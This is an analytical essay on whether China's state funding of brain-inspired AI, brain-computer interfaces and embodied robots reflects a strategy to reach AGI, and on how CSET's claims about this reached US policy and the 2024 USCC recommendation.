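The survey supports the research claim, since it found people working in the field who expect it to lead to AGI. It is much weaker evidence for the funding claim, because it records the scientists' forecasts, not their funders' reasons. Only 16 per cent thought a shortage of money was holding China back, while 92 per cent blamed weak basic research. That suggests the state was reasonably generous, but a state can fund brain science for many reasons. The AGI question was about brain-inspired AI, so the answers do not show what anyone expected of BCIs.

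### What the China Brain Project is for

In March 2016 the central government approved the China Brain Project, a 15-year programme with two "wings", brain disease and brain-inspired technology. Four months later the State Council described the project's purpose as seizing the "commanding heights" of frontier brain science. The State Council did not mention general AI in the passage that Hannas and colleagues quote.

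In November 2016 six scientists behind the China Brain Project, including the neuroscientist Pu Muming, CASIA's director Xu Bo and Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, described it in the journal *Neuron*. They wrote that they wanted to imitate the brain at several levels to meet "the grand challenge of making a general AI" that could handle several tasks, learn and adapt. This is the best evidence for the claim that China funds brain science to pursue AGI, because leading figures in a national programme explained in public what one part of it was for. But the government had approved the project eight months earlier, so the paper shows what the scientists hoped to do with the money more clearly than why officials granted it.

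The budgets are no easier to divide by motive. Hannas and colleagues found figures for several large institutions and projects in the field, though not all of them belong to the China Brain Project:

| Institution or project | Budget | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Sciences' brain atlas, begun 2012 | 600 million yuan over ten years | Mapping how brain regions work together, with brain-inspired AI added in 2015 |
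| Institute for brain imaging in Suzhou, founded 2016 | 450 million yuan over five years | Detailed maps of mammal brains, for medicine and for brain-inspired AI |
| Chinese Institute for Brain Research in Beijing, founded 2018 | 400 million yuan a year at full capacity | Neuroscience and brain-inspired computing |
| Brain-intelligence park in Shanghai, founded 2018 | $1.5 billion, then a second phase of $2.85 billion to the end of 2022 | Turning research on brain-inspired intelligence into products |

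The Suzhou institute lists both medicine and AI among its aims and uses the same microscopes for both. The Shanghai park has by far the most money and the clearest focus on brain-inspired intelligence. Its task is to turn research into products, a goal any city with an industrial policy might have.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the state took up brain science to get AGI. Hannas and colleagues listed 30 Chinese institutions that combine brain research with AI and found that their average founding year was 2013, four years earlier than the average for the country's new AI colleges and institutes. They present this as proof that the merging of brains and machines came first, but it also means that officials had reasons to fund this work well before AI became a national priority.

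Western governments have also funded brain science with mixed aims. The European Union's Human Brain Project (2013–2023) built brain-like computers and studied disease. The American BRAIN Initiative, also begun in 2013, has concentrated on tools for recording brains and on treating brain disorders. But IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded a separate programme, MICrONS, which mapped brain tissue in the hope of improving machine learning. Andreas Tolias of Baylor College of Medicine, whom Hannas and colleagues quote on the goals of the field, wanted to build the next generation of artificial neural networks on principles learned from the cortex. A CSET report could easily have cited the same statement by a Chinese professor as evidence of China's intentions.

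Chinese brain science therefore supports the research claim and, for the AI wing of the China Brain Project, a modest version of the funding claim. The state pays for work that its leading scientists describe as a step towards general AI, as American and European governments have done on a similar basis. The project does not support the strategy claim, because its official description sets a goal for brain science and it is the scientists who mention general AI.

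### BCI research beyond medicine

CSET's claim is harder to support for BCIs, because its own 2023 study noted that only a few of 4,078 Chinese papers on them had a specific AGI focus. In a separate study of the field published in March 2024, Hannas and colleagues looked for research that might improve the abilities of healthy people, a much broader category than AGI.

The team began with 1,562 papers from 2020 to 2022 by authors at Chinese institutions. Wang and Riesenhuber independently judged whether each showed a present or possible use of BCIs for "cognitive enhancement beyond restoring lost functionality". Both said yes to 106 papers, or 7 per cent. The team added 35 from other sources, followed up co-authors and references as it had in 2023, and ended with 663 papers and 114 patents. The 7 per cent is more useful than the final totals because it comes from a general search, before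 the team went looking for similar work.

Most of the 663 papers are about reading signals from the scalp. Many cover ways to reduce noise in those signals, help people communicate without moving, or detect emotions. Others cover monitoring attention or tiredness, so a device that detects drowsiness in drivers can count as cognitive enhancement. The patents include aids for piano practice and meditation and a way to prevent carsickness. Several studies, the closest to a partnership of minds, tested whether people could solve hard problems better by pooling their brain signals or by working with AI.

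Hannas and colleagues conclude that this research puts China in a position to achieve a "sought-after merger of human and machine intelligence". The two experts' assessments are more restrained and do not mention AGI. Riesenhuber thought it highly likely that Chinese teams would soon be able to record from and stimulate the brain at high speed with less surgery, and Wang saw a strong push towards everyday uses.

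Some people in the field do want to merge humans with AI. The start-up NeuraMatrix says it aims to augment human thinking by combining it with AI, and Tao Hu, the founder of NeuroXess, predicts the "digitization of humans". Gao Xiaorong of Tsinghua University, a pioneer of Chinese BCI research, said in 2023 that people would use BCIs to interact with superintelligence, which implies that the superintelligence would already have been built by other means. The ambition isn't unique to China. Elon Musk has similar hopes for his American company Neuralink, which NeuroXess uses as a benchmark.

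The official evidence mostly concerns patients and products. Hannas and colleagues cite ethics guidelines from February 2024 as an unambiguous statement that cognitive enhancement is a goal of Chinese BCI research. But the passages they quote only define five types of research, including "augmentative" BCI for healthy users, and a government may define a kind of research in order to regulate it.

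In the summer of 2025, China's industry ministry and six other central bodies issued policy opinions on building a BCI industry. Their targets are breakthroughs in the key technology by 2027 and two or three globally influential companies by 2030. That October, the Party's Central Committee named BCIs as a future source of economic growth.

Scientists at CASIA, which CSET counts among the main centres of Chinese AGI research, describe BCIs in much the same way. In the account on the Chinese Academy of Sciences website, they discuss paralysis, lost speech and safer electrodes, with better sleep, mood monitoring and attention as possible later uses. Scientists talking to a newspaper about patients have little reason to mention AGI, but the medical work is real and includes trials in which a stroke patient regained some movement and a man with the nerve disease ALS expressed whole sentences.

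In a December 2025 endnote, Hannas and colleagues state that the China Brain Project is designed so that revenue from treatments funds neuroscience aimed at advanced AI and cognitive enhancement. This would be important evidence, because it would connect the medical work to the pursuit of AGI through a budget. They cite their own 2020 report. Its list of funding sources includes state grants, local governments, foreign institutes and company investment, but not revenue from treatments. The report describes the project's "wings" as fields of research, not sources of funding.

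The research claim therefore holds for BCIs only in a weak form, since a few papers and several prominent people connect the field with general intelligence. Medicine, industrial policy and consumer products explain the state's support without AGI as a motive. The evidence does not establish the funding claim or the strategy claim.

### A laboratory under a general

Defence is another possible motive. *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC’s AI Push*, an article in the Jamestown Foundation's journal China Brief, describes Qiyuan Lab, a state laboratory in Beijing with 1,000 to 2,000 staff. Its head is Liao Xiangke, a major general in the People's Liberation Army who also oversees a series of military university supercomputers. The lab set up a "bio-intelligence" department in early 2023 and has since advertised for specialists in brain imaging and BCIs, as well as a supervisor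 for an animal-testing facility.

China Brief infers that some of the work is sensitive, partly because few current employees name the laboratory on recruitment sites. The job advertisements are good evidence that an institution with close military ties is doing BCI research, but they don't show what the research is for. An army could want BCIs to control equipment, monitor pilots for fatigue or treat wounded soldiers, and none of these requires AGI.

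Liao has said that the laboratory's main focus is LLMs, so it is a poor example of a state betting on a different route to AGI. If Qiyuan has any bearing on AGI, it is probably through its LLM work. China Brief does not mention AGI. It suspects central coordination because Qiyuan's counterparts elsewhere advertised for overseas scientists at similar times and in similar words, but this suggests only that recruitment was coordinated.

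### Robots and the top of the scale

Robots support CSET's argument better than BCIs do, because many leading Chinese scientists say explicitly that embodied AI leads to AGI. Hannas and colleagues collected such statements in December 2025. Tan Tieniu calls embodiment the only way to sustain the development of AI, and Zhang Bo of Tsinghua wrote an article for the overseas edition of *People's Daily* titled "Embodied Intelligence Drives the Realization of AGI". In March 2025, attendees at a national conference on embodied AI agreed that embodied AI was an important technical path to AGI.

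The same study's timeline of official actions runs from the city of Beijing's measures of May 2023 to the Central Committee's plenum of October 2025. Between those dates, the industry ministry called for robotics projects, and robot centres in Beijing and Shanghai rose from local to national status. The state clearly supports embodied AI at every level, but the funders say less about AGI than the scientists do.

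The city of Beijing's plan of February 2025 calls for 10,000 robots and a 100-billion-yuan industrial cluster. Hannas and colleagues reproduce its key tasks under the headings of technology, research platforms, demonstrations and the local industry. The tasks include better sensors, domestic chips, shared training data and the use of robots in factories and shops. None of them mentions AGI. Shanghai's "AGI innovation tasks" of April 2025 do use the term, but the first task is computing infrastructure for training robots.

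The national standards library's grading guide of October 2024 makes AGI the highest of its five grades. This shows that the guide's writers regard AGI as the natural end point of the field, but it doesn't commit anyone to reaching it. The scale for self-driving cars similarly has a top level for cars that can drive anywhere in any conditions, and many carmakers use the scale without planning to build such a car.

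Hannas and colleagues also counted papers from January 2022 to September 2025 with "embodied intelligence", "embodied AI" or a similar term in the title or abstract. Output rose steadily from the second quarter of 2023 and jumped in the second quarter of 2025. Tsinghua University led with 43 papers, followed by Peking University with 26. The twelve leading institutions together had 199, a total that may count shared papers more than once. These are small numbers for nearly four years, although many researchers probably work on robots without using these terms.

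The search did not require any connection with AGI, so a paper on a robot's grip counts as much as one on general intelligence. The study's attempt to link the papers to policy is also weak. It connects a temporary rise in the first quarter of 2023 with the opening of robot centres in Beijing and Shanghai, but its own timeline dates the Beijing centre to November of that year.

### Why else China would want robots

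Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment studied the same policies and put AGI fifth among five goals. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025), in *Embodied AI*, give different kinds of evidence for each one:

| Goal | Main evidence that Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer give |
|---|---|
| Economic growth | A 2024 report by a research body under the industry ministry, and Xi Jinping's emphasis on the "real economy" of goods and services |
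| Coping with an ageing population | The same report, which foresees robots in dangerous jobs |
| Military strength | An article in the army's newspaper about machines that decide and act on the battlefield |
| Influence abroad | The authors' inference from China's plans to share AI with other countries |
| AGI | The industry ministry's research body again, and scientists such as Zhang Bo |

The ministry's research body argues that robots could raise productivity, make up for labour shortages and help to achieve AGI. Because the body advises a ministry with money to spend, its argument is better evidence for the funding claim than a professor's speech, though it doesn't show that the ministry has accepted the advice.

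MERICS puts even less emphasis on AGI. *Embodied AI* (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026) attributes the robot boom mainly to a shortage of workers, rising wages, strong car and electronics industries, and the wish to keep whole supply chains in China. (The first author is Wendy Chang, not CSET's Huey-Meei Chang.) It mentions AGI once, as a possible benefit, and cites the Carnegie and CSET reports for this, so it is not a third independent finding.

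Most of the robots China buys are unrelated to general intelligence. According to Chang and colleagues, Chinese companies made about 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, roughly 90 per cent of the world's total, compared with more than half a million industrial robots a year. Most of the industrial robots are fixed machines that do one job.

The humanoids are not yet worth their price. They cost between 300,000 and 500,000 yuan each, while a Chinese securities firm put the break-even price at 160,000 yuan, twice the yearly cost of a worker. That estimate assumes one robot can replace one worker. The founder of UBTech, a leading manufacturer, says humanoids are only half as efficient as people, which would put the break-even price closer to 80,000 yuan unless the robots worked longer hours.

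The Chinese government may support unprofitable robots because it hopes to build a leading industry, which is a simpler explanation than the pursuit of AGI, though AGI could be the goal. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, and Chang and colleagues, both compare robots with electric cars, which Chinese governments supported through years of waste and overproduction until the industry led the world. That success gives officials a reason to subsidise unprofitable robots, even ones that will never be generally intelligent.

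The work is also organised like the car industry. According to Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, the central government encourages provinces to experiment and intends to extend what works. Each province builds on its own companies. Beijing favours chips, Shanghai components such as sensors, Guangdong and Zhejiang humanoids, and Hubei smart vehicles. Without detailed central guidance, the provinces may duplicate one another's efforts. China now has about 150 humanoid makers, and an official of the national planning commission has warned publicly that a crowded market could lead to overproduction and less money for research.

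Still, the central government directs embodied AI more than any other field that CSET connects with AGI. Embodied AI features in the premier's report and the five-year plan. The industry ministry has a committee to set standards for humanoids, and Chang and colleagues describe new state venture funds worth 1 trillion yuan over 20 years for robotics and other emerging technologies. This supports the claim that the state is coordinating the work, but not that its purpose is AGI, because the central documents treat robots as an industry. The statements about AGI come from scientists, a ministry's advisers and a few local or technical documents.

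The research claim is well supported for robots, since prominent scientists both do the work and describe it as a path to AGI. AGI is also plausibly a secondary motive for the funding, as the city of Beijing and the industry ministry's researchers have both linked embodied AI to general AI. But growth, the shortage of workers and defence would justify most of the spending on their own, and the central leadership might well have chosen nearly the same robot policy without considering AGI.

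## Whether these routes are alternatives to large models

The idea that China might reach AGI by a route the United States neglects depends on brain-inspired and embodied AI being alternatives to LLMs. If they are additions to LLMs, the two countries are mostly building the same thing. Hannas and colleagues argued in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (January 2025) that these routes are alternatives. They argued that leading Chinese scientists doubt LLMs alone can reach general AI, that these scientists' papers bear this out, and that the state backs other routes. They wrote that the difference "may give China an advantage".

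### Ten scientists, three positions

They quote or summarise ten scientists, who disagree with one another more than the report's title suggests:

| View of large models | Scientists | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Useful, but not enough alone | Tang Jie, Zhang Yaqin, Huang Tiejun, Xu Bo, Pu Muming | Large models combined with bodies, physical laws or ideas from the brain |
| Seriously flawed, or not improved enough by size | Zheng Qinghua, Li Wu | Less waste and better logic (Zheng); networks that work more like the brain (Li) |
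| The wrong route | Zhu Songchun, Zeng Yi, Shen Xiangyang | A machine driven by values (Zhu); a copy of the brain's structure (Zeng); a clear theory of intelligence (Shen) |

Tang is the least likely critic in the table because he founded the LLM company Zhipu (Z.ai). He says in the report that scaling, which means improving models by making them bigger and training them on more data, "still has a long way to go". But he thinks human-level AI will also have to act in the world, and that studying the brain may help. Huang also expects scaling to keep working, but wants to combine statistical models with brain-inspired and embodied ones. Xu and Pu think interacting with an environment will help LLMs develop into general AI. They would go further than Tang in changing how the models learn, perhaps replacing the standard training algorithm with one closer to biology.

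Zhu is much harsher, comparing China's progress on LLMs to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Zeng, who is building a system from spiking neural networks, believes that only a machine that mirrors the brain can be truly intelligent.

If LLMs are necessary but insufficient, as the first group holds, the country with the best LLMs already has the main component and needs to find the rest. If they are the wrong route, as the third group holds, that country's lead matters little and a rival could overtake it with an unexpected approach. Hannas and colleagues usually word the Chinese doubts carefully, as doubts about LLMs "by themselves", but elsewhere they refer to Chinese claims about "the non-viability of LLMs as a path to GAI", a view that only the third group clearly holds.

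Hannas and colleagues found the ten critics by reviewing statements by senior scientists at leading research institutes, which leaves out most of the people who build China's best models. They give no figure for scientists who expect LLMs to succeed. The ten critics show that some respected Chinese scientists have doubts about LLMs, but not how common those doubts are.

Western scientists have the same doubts. The report cites Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief, who said that models like ChatGPT would not reach human intelligence, and Ben Goertzel, who thought LLMs were a promising component of a general AI but could not become one on their own. Shen attributes his view to the American critic Gary Marcus. Hannas and colleagues give a sensible explanation for the resemblance, which is that scientists in both countries face the same problems and talk to each other. Any difference must therefore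 lie in what Chinese companies and officials do about these shared doubts.

### The missing reasoning engine

Hannas and colleagues also made their own technical argument that LLMs have "no explicit mechanisms" for reasoning or for telling facts from hallucinations, and that there was no theoretical basis for hoping these abilities would emerge from predicting the next word. Developers had improved the results by having models write out intermediate steps, but Hannas and colleagues wrote that this did not supply the missing "reasoning engine", and compared such repairs to a game of whack-a-mole. They thought LLMs might be good enough for cover letters and travel itineraries, where a person can judge the output.

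LLM-based systems have since done far more than that. In October 2026, the computer scientists Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted two standard assumptions about how fast a computer can solve certain basic problems, using a proof produced by an internal Anthropic model. In November, Khanna, Putterman and Song published a faster way to find the cheapest network connecting a set of points, a problem open for decades, and credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. That month, AI also helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

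Developers can improve a model's reasoning without building a separate reasoning engine. They give the model problems whose answers a computer can check, let it write out many attempts, and adjust it so that the steps behind correct answers become more likely. *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), ChinaTalk's translated record of a Beijing summit, includes Tang's account of how Zhipu did this. Users had complained that its model could not program a playable version of Plants vs. Zombies, so the company collected many programming environments and trained the model in them.

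This method is a form of reinforcement learning, which Hannas and colleagues list among the successes of brain-inspired AI because it imitates how the brain learns from rewards. Their example is AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go. By that standard, today's LLMs are partly brain-inspired, and the companies that were supposedly neglecting the brain have benefited from research on it. This is a good argument for funding brain research, but it makes the division between LLMs and their alternatives much less clear.

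The proofs refute the claim that LLMs could not reason without a different kind of machine, but they don't show that LLMs are sufficient for AGI. Proofs and programs are unusually easy to check, so they suit this sort of training, but much human work has no such test. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that its Claude Fable 5.2 did acceptable work on 41.3 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index benchmark. The best system had managed 2.5 per cent a year earlier, so progress has been extremely fast, but the model still failed on more than half of the projects.

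Hallucination has been harder to fix. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found in November that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had guessed on only 4 per cent in October. Gemini's low rate is hard to reconcile with the report's view that attempts to fix hallucination had run into dead ends, though the problem can evidently still be severe in a leading model.

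Other abilities may still need new ideas. Tang said in January 2026 that models were still poor at remembering and at learning continuously, and a robot working in an unfamiliar kitchen would need to do both. Brain-inspired methods might also be cheaper. But the argument for replacing LLMs was strongest when they seemed unable to reason at all.

### What the laboratory heads said

Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted the summit, AGI-Next, on 10 January 2026. The main speakers were Tang, Yang Zhilin of the LLM company Moonshot, Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent. People who build LLMs are as one-sided a sample as the critics in the CSET report, but Tang belongs to both groups, so his speech helps show what his doubts mean in practice.

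Tang is one of the report's main sources for the claim that Chinese AI research is diverse. Yet he recalled that in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, his Tsinghua laboratory stopped work on graph neural networks and knowledge graphs, two other kinds of AI in which it had a strong international position, and moved everyone to large models.

Tang planned to keep scaling in 2026 while looking for new approaches, especially to memory, continual learning and the combination of sight, sound and touch. He also proposed that laboratories measure "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence per unit of investment. In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), another translation of the discussion, he calls brute-force scaling "the dumbest way" to raise the upper limit of intelligence. ChinaTalk's version includes the same criticism, but he then concedes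 that scaling does bring gains. Readers who saw the criticism without the concession could easily mistake Tang for an opponent of LLMs.

Several speakers expected the new approach to be AI that keeps learning by itself. When asked which company was most likely to lead such a change by 2027, Yao named OpenAI. He said that people in China still prefer safer problems, such as training a large model, which is difficult but known to be possible. Chinese teams are confident they can work that out within months, he said, but few want to try long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether any method will succeed.

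Lin was also cautious, citing limited computing power. He estimated that American companies have ten to a hundred times as much as Chinese ones, and said they devote a huge amount of it to next-generation research. Serving existing customers uses most of his own team's computing power. He put the chance that the world's leading AI company will be Chinese in three to five years at 20 per cent, which he called very optimistic. Yao thought the chance was quite high.

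The January 2025 report ends by contrasting a China that patiently directs long-term research with Western companies that chase quick profits. Yao and Lin contradict this, saying that the Americans are the ones who can afford risky research. But they were speaking of companies, and the report's argument is about the state. Tang gave that argument some support. He said that universities once had almost no advanced chips for such work but now have perhaps a tenth as many as industry, and he expects professors to produce new ideas as a result. He also suggested that the government could help to free talented people from routine delivery work. Speakers who want public money have a reason to stress what is missing, but their complaints are hard to reconcile with the idea that the state already steers China's best AI researchers towards unproven routes.

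### AI that improves itself

If the next advance is AI that keeps learning, it could come from AI that writes its successors' code, as American laboratories mostly expect, or from robots, the route many of the Chinese scientists and founders in Qian's account prefer. Alibaba's Eddie Wu argues that a model trained on a fixed dataset is limited by what people have already expressed. He thinks a system operating in the world could correct itself after every interaction and eventually redesign its own training.

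Robots would do this using a world model, which predicts how their surroundings will change when they act. This would let them plan by simulating physical consequences, whereas a reasoning LLM plans by writing out steps in words. BAAI, the Beijing institute that built Wudao 2.0, predicted that in 2026 world models would become the main route to AGI, as the field moved from predicting the next word to predicting the next state of the world.

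Chinese companies and local governments are building parts of the loop that Wu describes, though Qian notes that nobody has yet closed it. Ant Group has released a "universal brain" for robots, LingBot-VLA, and calls it a step towards AGI. Local governments have paid for training camps where hundreds of robots practise everyday tasks, some of them remotely controlled by people, to produce data that text cannot supply. Researchers at Tsinghua have proposed a machine that would revise its own memory, goals and body as well as its model.

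Most of this work extends large models. The "VLA" in Ant's product name stands for vision-language-action, a kind of model that takes in images and instructions and produces movements. Lin said at the summit that building such a model, like building one that writes code, essentially means turning language into action. A country that falls behind in large models would therefore probably fall behind in this kind of embodied AI too.

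Embodied AI may reduce China's dependence on scarce chips, but it doesn't remove it. A robot can gather data without a giant data centre, which is part of the appeal that Qian describes, but developers still have to train a model on that data. In the Asia Society report on the 2026 World AI Conference, Alvin Wang Graylin writes that China's robot hardware is excellent and that the real constraint is software and training, "the layer most exposed to compute restrictions".

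Chinese laboratories are also working on self-improvement through software, usually without calling it that. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, whose system found more than 100 new network designs, also records how its AI agents use tools and feeds the records back into training. Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot are investing heavily in agents that write code. Qian points out that automating programming is useful regardless of one's beliefs about AGI, so one need not assume a strategy to explain this work. This work also means that the best-known Chinese and American laboratories are doing much the same thing, whatever their leaders say about the nature of intelligence.

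### Where the money goes

Spending is a better guide than speeches to which route matters most. The government approved the China Brain Project in 2016, but its research phase began only in September 2021, according to Lu's *China Brain Project*. The first 59 projects had a budget of about 3.2 billion yuan. The China Brain Project covers five fields, including brain disorders and child development, and only one is brain-inspired computing and brain-computer intelligence. A 2022 *Science* article, quoted in the University of Tsukuba's *Journal Club (September 21, 2022)*, puts the budget under the five-year plan then in force at 5 billion yuan, with more likely to follow.

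Tencent's capital expenditure was 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars, Anxieties about Profit Payback*. At that rate, Tencent spends an amount equal to the Brain Project's five-year budget in less than six days. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan in the same quarter, and ByteDance was planning 160 billion for the year, as Asianet Newsable's *China’s Tech Giants Race To Close AI Capex Gap With US Rivals* (2025) reported. The Daily Star's *China’s slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing* (2025) cites a Bank of America estimate of up to 700 billion yuan for China's total AI capital expenditure in 2025. The Brain Project's budget of roughly 1 billion yuan a year is about one seven-hundredth of that.

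The comparison is unfair in one respect, because companies use data centres to serve customers as well as to develop models, while research grants pay mostly for people and equipment. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) gives a narrower figure. The Alibaba division that contains its model laboratory and Qwen apps lost 10.5 billion yuan in the third quarter, on revenue of 4.4 billion. Part of that loss is the cost of answering users' questions, but the three-month total is still about twice the Brain Project's five-year budget.

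Estimates of the state's spending vary widely. *Rare public row erupts over funding for US$16 billion China Brain Project* (Bruening 2024), an unattributed repost, puts the whole project at 100 billion yuan. That is probably far too high, but spread over the project's planned 15 years it would still come to less than 7 billion yuan a year. Local governments add a good deal. The second phase of Shanghai's brain-intelligence park had a budget of $2.85 billion, about 25% of what Tencent spent in that quarter. Companies spend so much more on large models that no plausible correction to these figures would reverse the comparison.

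Much of the state's own AI money also goes to large models. The flagship research project that grew out of the State Council's 2017 plan published its first public call for 2026 as 新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项专项办公室's *新一代人工智能国家科技重大专项2026年度第一批公开项目申报指南*. The call offers money for AI agents that do science, scientific data and computing systems, and none of its six tasks is about brain-inspired AI. One task is to build a toolkit that detects and repairs large models' hallucinations in scientific work and cuts their rate by at least 15 per cent. Hannas and colleagues compared this kind of repair to whack-a-mole. Applicants must also find at least four yuan elsewhere for every yuan of central government funding, so companies and other outside funders have a large say in what gets built.

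Other funding calls fall in between. The NSFC's latest guide to its programme for explainable and generalizable AI, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南* (2026), criticizes deep learning as fragile, hard to explain and too dependent on data. This criticism from a state funder is very close to the scientists' own. The guide's remedies include a better theory of deep learning and methods that combine learning with rules. A provincial guide, *2026年度省科技重大专项项目指南* (2026), promises breakthroughs in general AI and then lists tasks on large models for particular industries, AI agents and embodied robots.

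### A small hedge

The brain research is still significant. Science's *China launches ambitious collaboration to map primate brains* calls the China Brain Project one of the largest basic research initiatives in the country's history. The project is continuing. In March 2026 the NSFC (国家自然科学基金委员会, 2026) invited proposals for at least 32 research directions, generally with one project for each, and the projects can run as late as December 2030. A separate national project funds brain-inspired chips and the software to run them, according to NYU Shanghai's *National Science & Technology Major Projects on “Brain-inspired Computing High-Performance Chips and Core Software”* (2025).

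A hedge of this size can make sense even for a government that expects LLMs to succeed. Early research is cheap because it depends more on ideas than on data centres, so the gap in spending overstates how much less seriously the government takes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that LLMs stall and, if they do, a 10 per cent chance that brain-inspired AI works. The hedge would then pay off in one case in a hundred. Spending 1 billion yuan a year for ten years would be worthwhile if success brought more than 1 trillion yuan, even without counting any medical benefits. The State Council wanted China's core AI industry to reach that size by 2030.

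China, unlike the United States, also has reason to hedge against restricted access to advanced chips. In November 2026 Washington tightened the rules on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips abroad. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that Z.ai has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and that Moonshot has warned that major releases could take more than a year instead of six months. An approach that needed much less computing power would be valuable to China even if LLMs kept improving. Officials could therefore fund brain-inspired chips without sharing Zhu's view that LLMs are a dead end.

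A successful hedge might still not give China a lasting lead. Yao remarked that Chinese teams quickly copy whatever somebody has shown to be possible, but American companies would also quickly copy a Chinese discovery, and with far more computing power. Hannas and Chang themselves argued in 2021 that theory spreads freely across borders. China would keep an advantage mainly if the discovery depended on something harder to copy, such as special chips or data from millions of working robots.

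It is also unclear whether anyone designed the hedge. The NSFC runs the brain programme, while the AI and brain-inspired chip projects have their own offices. The science and finance ministries set common requirements for these major projects each year, so they could weigh one route against another. But the published calls only invite applications within each programme, so they can't show whether anyone moves money between routes, which would be the sign of a deliberate hedge.

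## How the claims reached US policy, and what a misreading would cost

US officials have had to respond to China's interest in AGI without knowing whether anyone in the Chinese government is directing it. By the time the CSET team's findings reached officials and newspapers, they were stated more confidently than in the original studies. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress called for a crash programme to build AGI first. The CSET team did not make that recommendation, and its work on AGI seems to have had little influence on it.

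### From study to headline

In their 2023 study, Hannas and his co-authors admitted that outsiders could not reproduce their choice of papers, and that modelling human thought might not be the quickest way to AGI. Newsweek later cited the study in an article on Chinese AGI research. CSET publicised the article in a short notice that describes Chinese scientists and "the government" as focusing on AGI. The notice repeats the authors' call for more monitoring but omits both caveats.

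Newsweek also profiled the team's report on Wuhan. CSET's notice of the profile describes the Chinese work as distinct from the LLM approach, although one of the two Wuhan projects centres on a large model. CSET, like the journalists, therefore left out the qualifications.

In July 2025, The Washington Times reported on the presentation Georgetown experts gave to senior US officials. The article opens with China "racing" to merge man and machine, and later describes the Communist Party as eagerly pursuing AGI and superintelligence. That description amounts to the strategy claim. The newspaper does not name the officials or report any decision that followed the presentation.

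It kept the qualifications that "merger" can be figurative or literal and that nobody knows how much China spends on alternatives to large models. It left out that the team had hand-picked its papers and that few Chinese papers on brain-computer interfaces concern AGI. It also described the details of China's work as "shrouded in secrecy", even though CSET's analysts built their case from published papers and government websites.

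Some of the confidence came from Hannas. He told the newspaper that nobody would get human-equivalent AI just by making models larger, that AI would eventually need a body, and that "China gets this." In 2023 he and his co-authors had called the debate over LLMs and their alternatives "far from resolved".

Hannas also estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the Chinese government's spending on AGI may go to routes other than large models. He based this on the number of funding items he had seen in government documents, but items can differ greatly in size. As a hypothetical example, if a government funded four brain-inspired projects at 10 million yuan each and six large-model projects at 100 million each, the brain-inspired projects would make up 40 per cent of the items but about 6 per cent of the money. The estimate also leaves out private companies' far larger spending on large models.

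The newspaper's other evidence concerns Bijan and Saied Tadayon, whose American company makes brain-inspired image-recognition software. In 2018 they won a start-up competition that China's science ministry supported. Bijan Tadayon then toured three Chinese cities. One of the officials he met there, who claimed to work in private equity, offered $30 million for a fifth of the company if it moved its headquarters to China. An investor might make that offer to any promising image-recognition company, so it is weak evidence of a plan for AGI.

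The idea of an AI race also reached the government in other ways. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a WIRED report that traces the US chip export controls of October 2022 to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. Those controls target the chips that companies need for large models, so the thesis about neglected routes to AGI had little influence on them.

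### The commission's Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) reports to Congress every year. In the technology chapter of its 2024 report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, it recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, so that suppliers fill orders for them before others.

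The commission presented plenty of evidence about Chinese AI, most of it about capability. It described the State Council's 2017 plan as a strategy for leading the world in AI, without mentioning AGI. It judged that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, computing power and models. It cited engineers who thought Chinese generative AI was at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, who put the gap at two years or more. None of this shows that the Chinese government was trying to reach AGI first. The Washington Times (2024) described the project's aim as AI that surpasses anything China has created, but according to the commission's assessment, the United States already had such AI.

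USCC did use work by other CSET analysts. Ngor Luong of CSET testified at its February 2024 hearing, which the commissioner Jacob Helberg co-chaired. Her testimony, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, covers investment, institutions and regulation. The commission also drew on CSET studies of Huawei's chips, Chinese military contracts and state-backed investment funds. Luong and two colleagues found that most of these funds fall short of their ambitions. It cited Ding and Toner too, who had warned against exaggerating China's AI capabilities. The commission's notes on chips, computing power, models and data do not cite Hannas or Chang.

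The commission discussed subjects related to these claims in a few places but used the material differently. CASIA's model Zidong Taichu appears in a diagram of software that runs on Huawei's chips. The commission treated humanoid robots as an industrial and military technology and wanted Congress to consider restricting imports of advanced ones. It also called the number of published papers "a flawed metric at best" for judging Chinese progress in AI.

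The remedies differ even more. A project built on contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies would probably put still more money into large models, whereas CSET quotes Hannas as saying that "pouring billions more into data centers" is not enough and that the US needs competing approaches.

### Threadbare evidence, and the replies

Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". On the day the commission published its report, the journalist Garrison Lovely called the evidence "threadbare" in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He had searched the report for support and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the recommendations. He asked why the commissioners had left out their evidence, if they had any, but did not claim to know that China wasn't racing.

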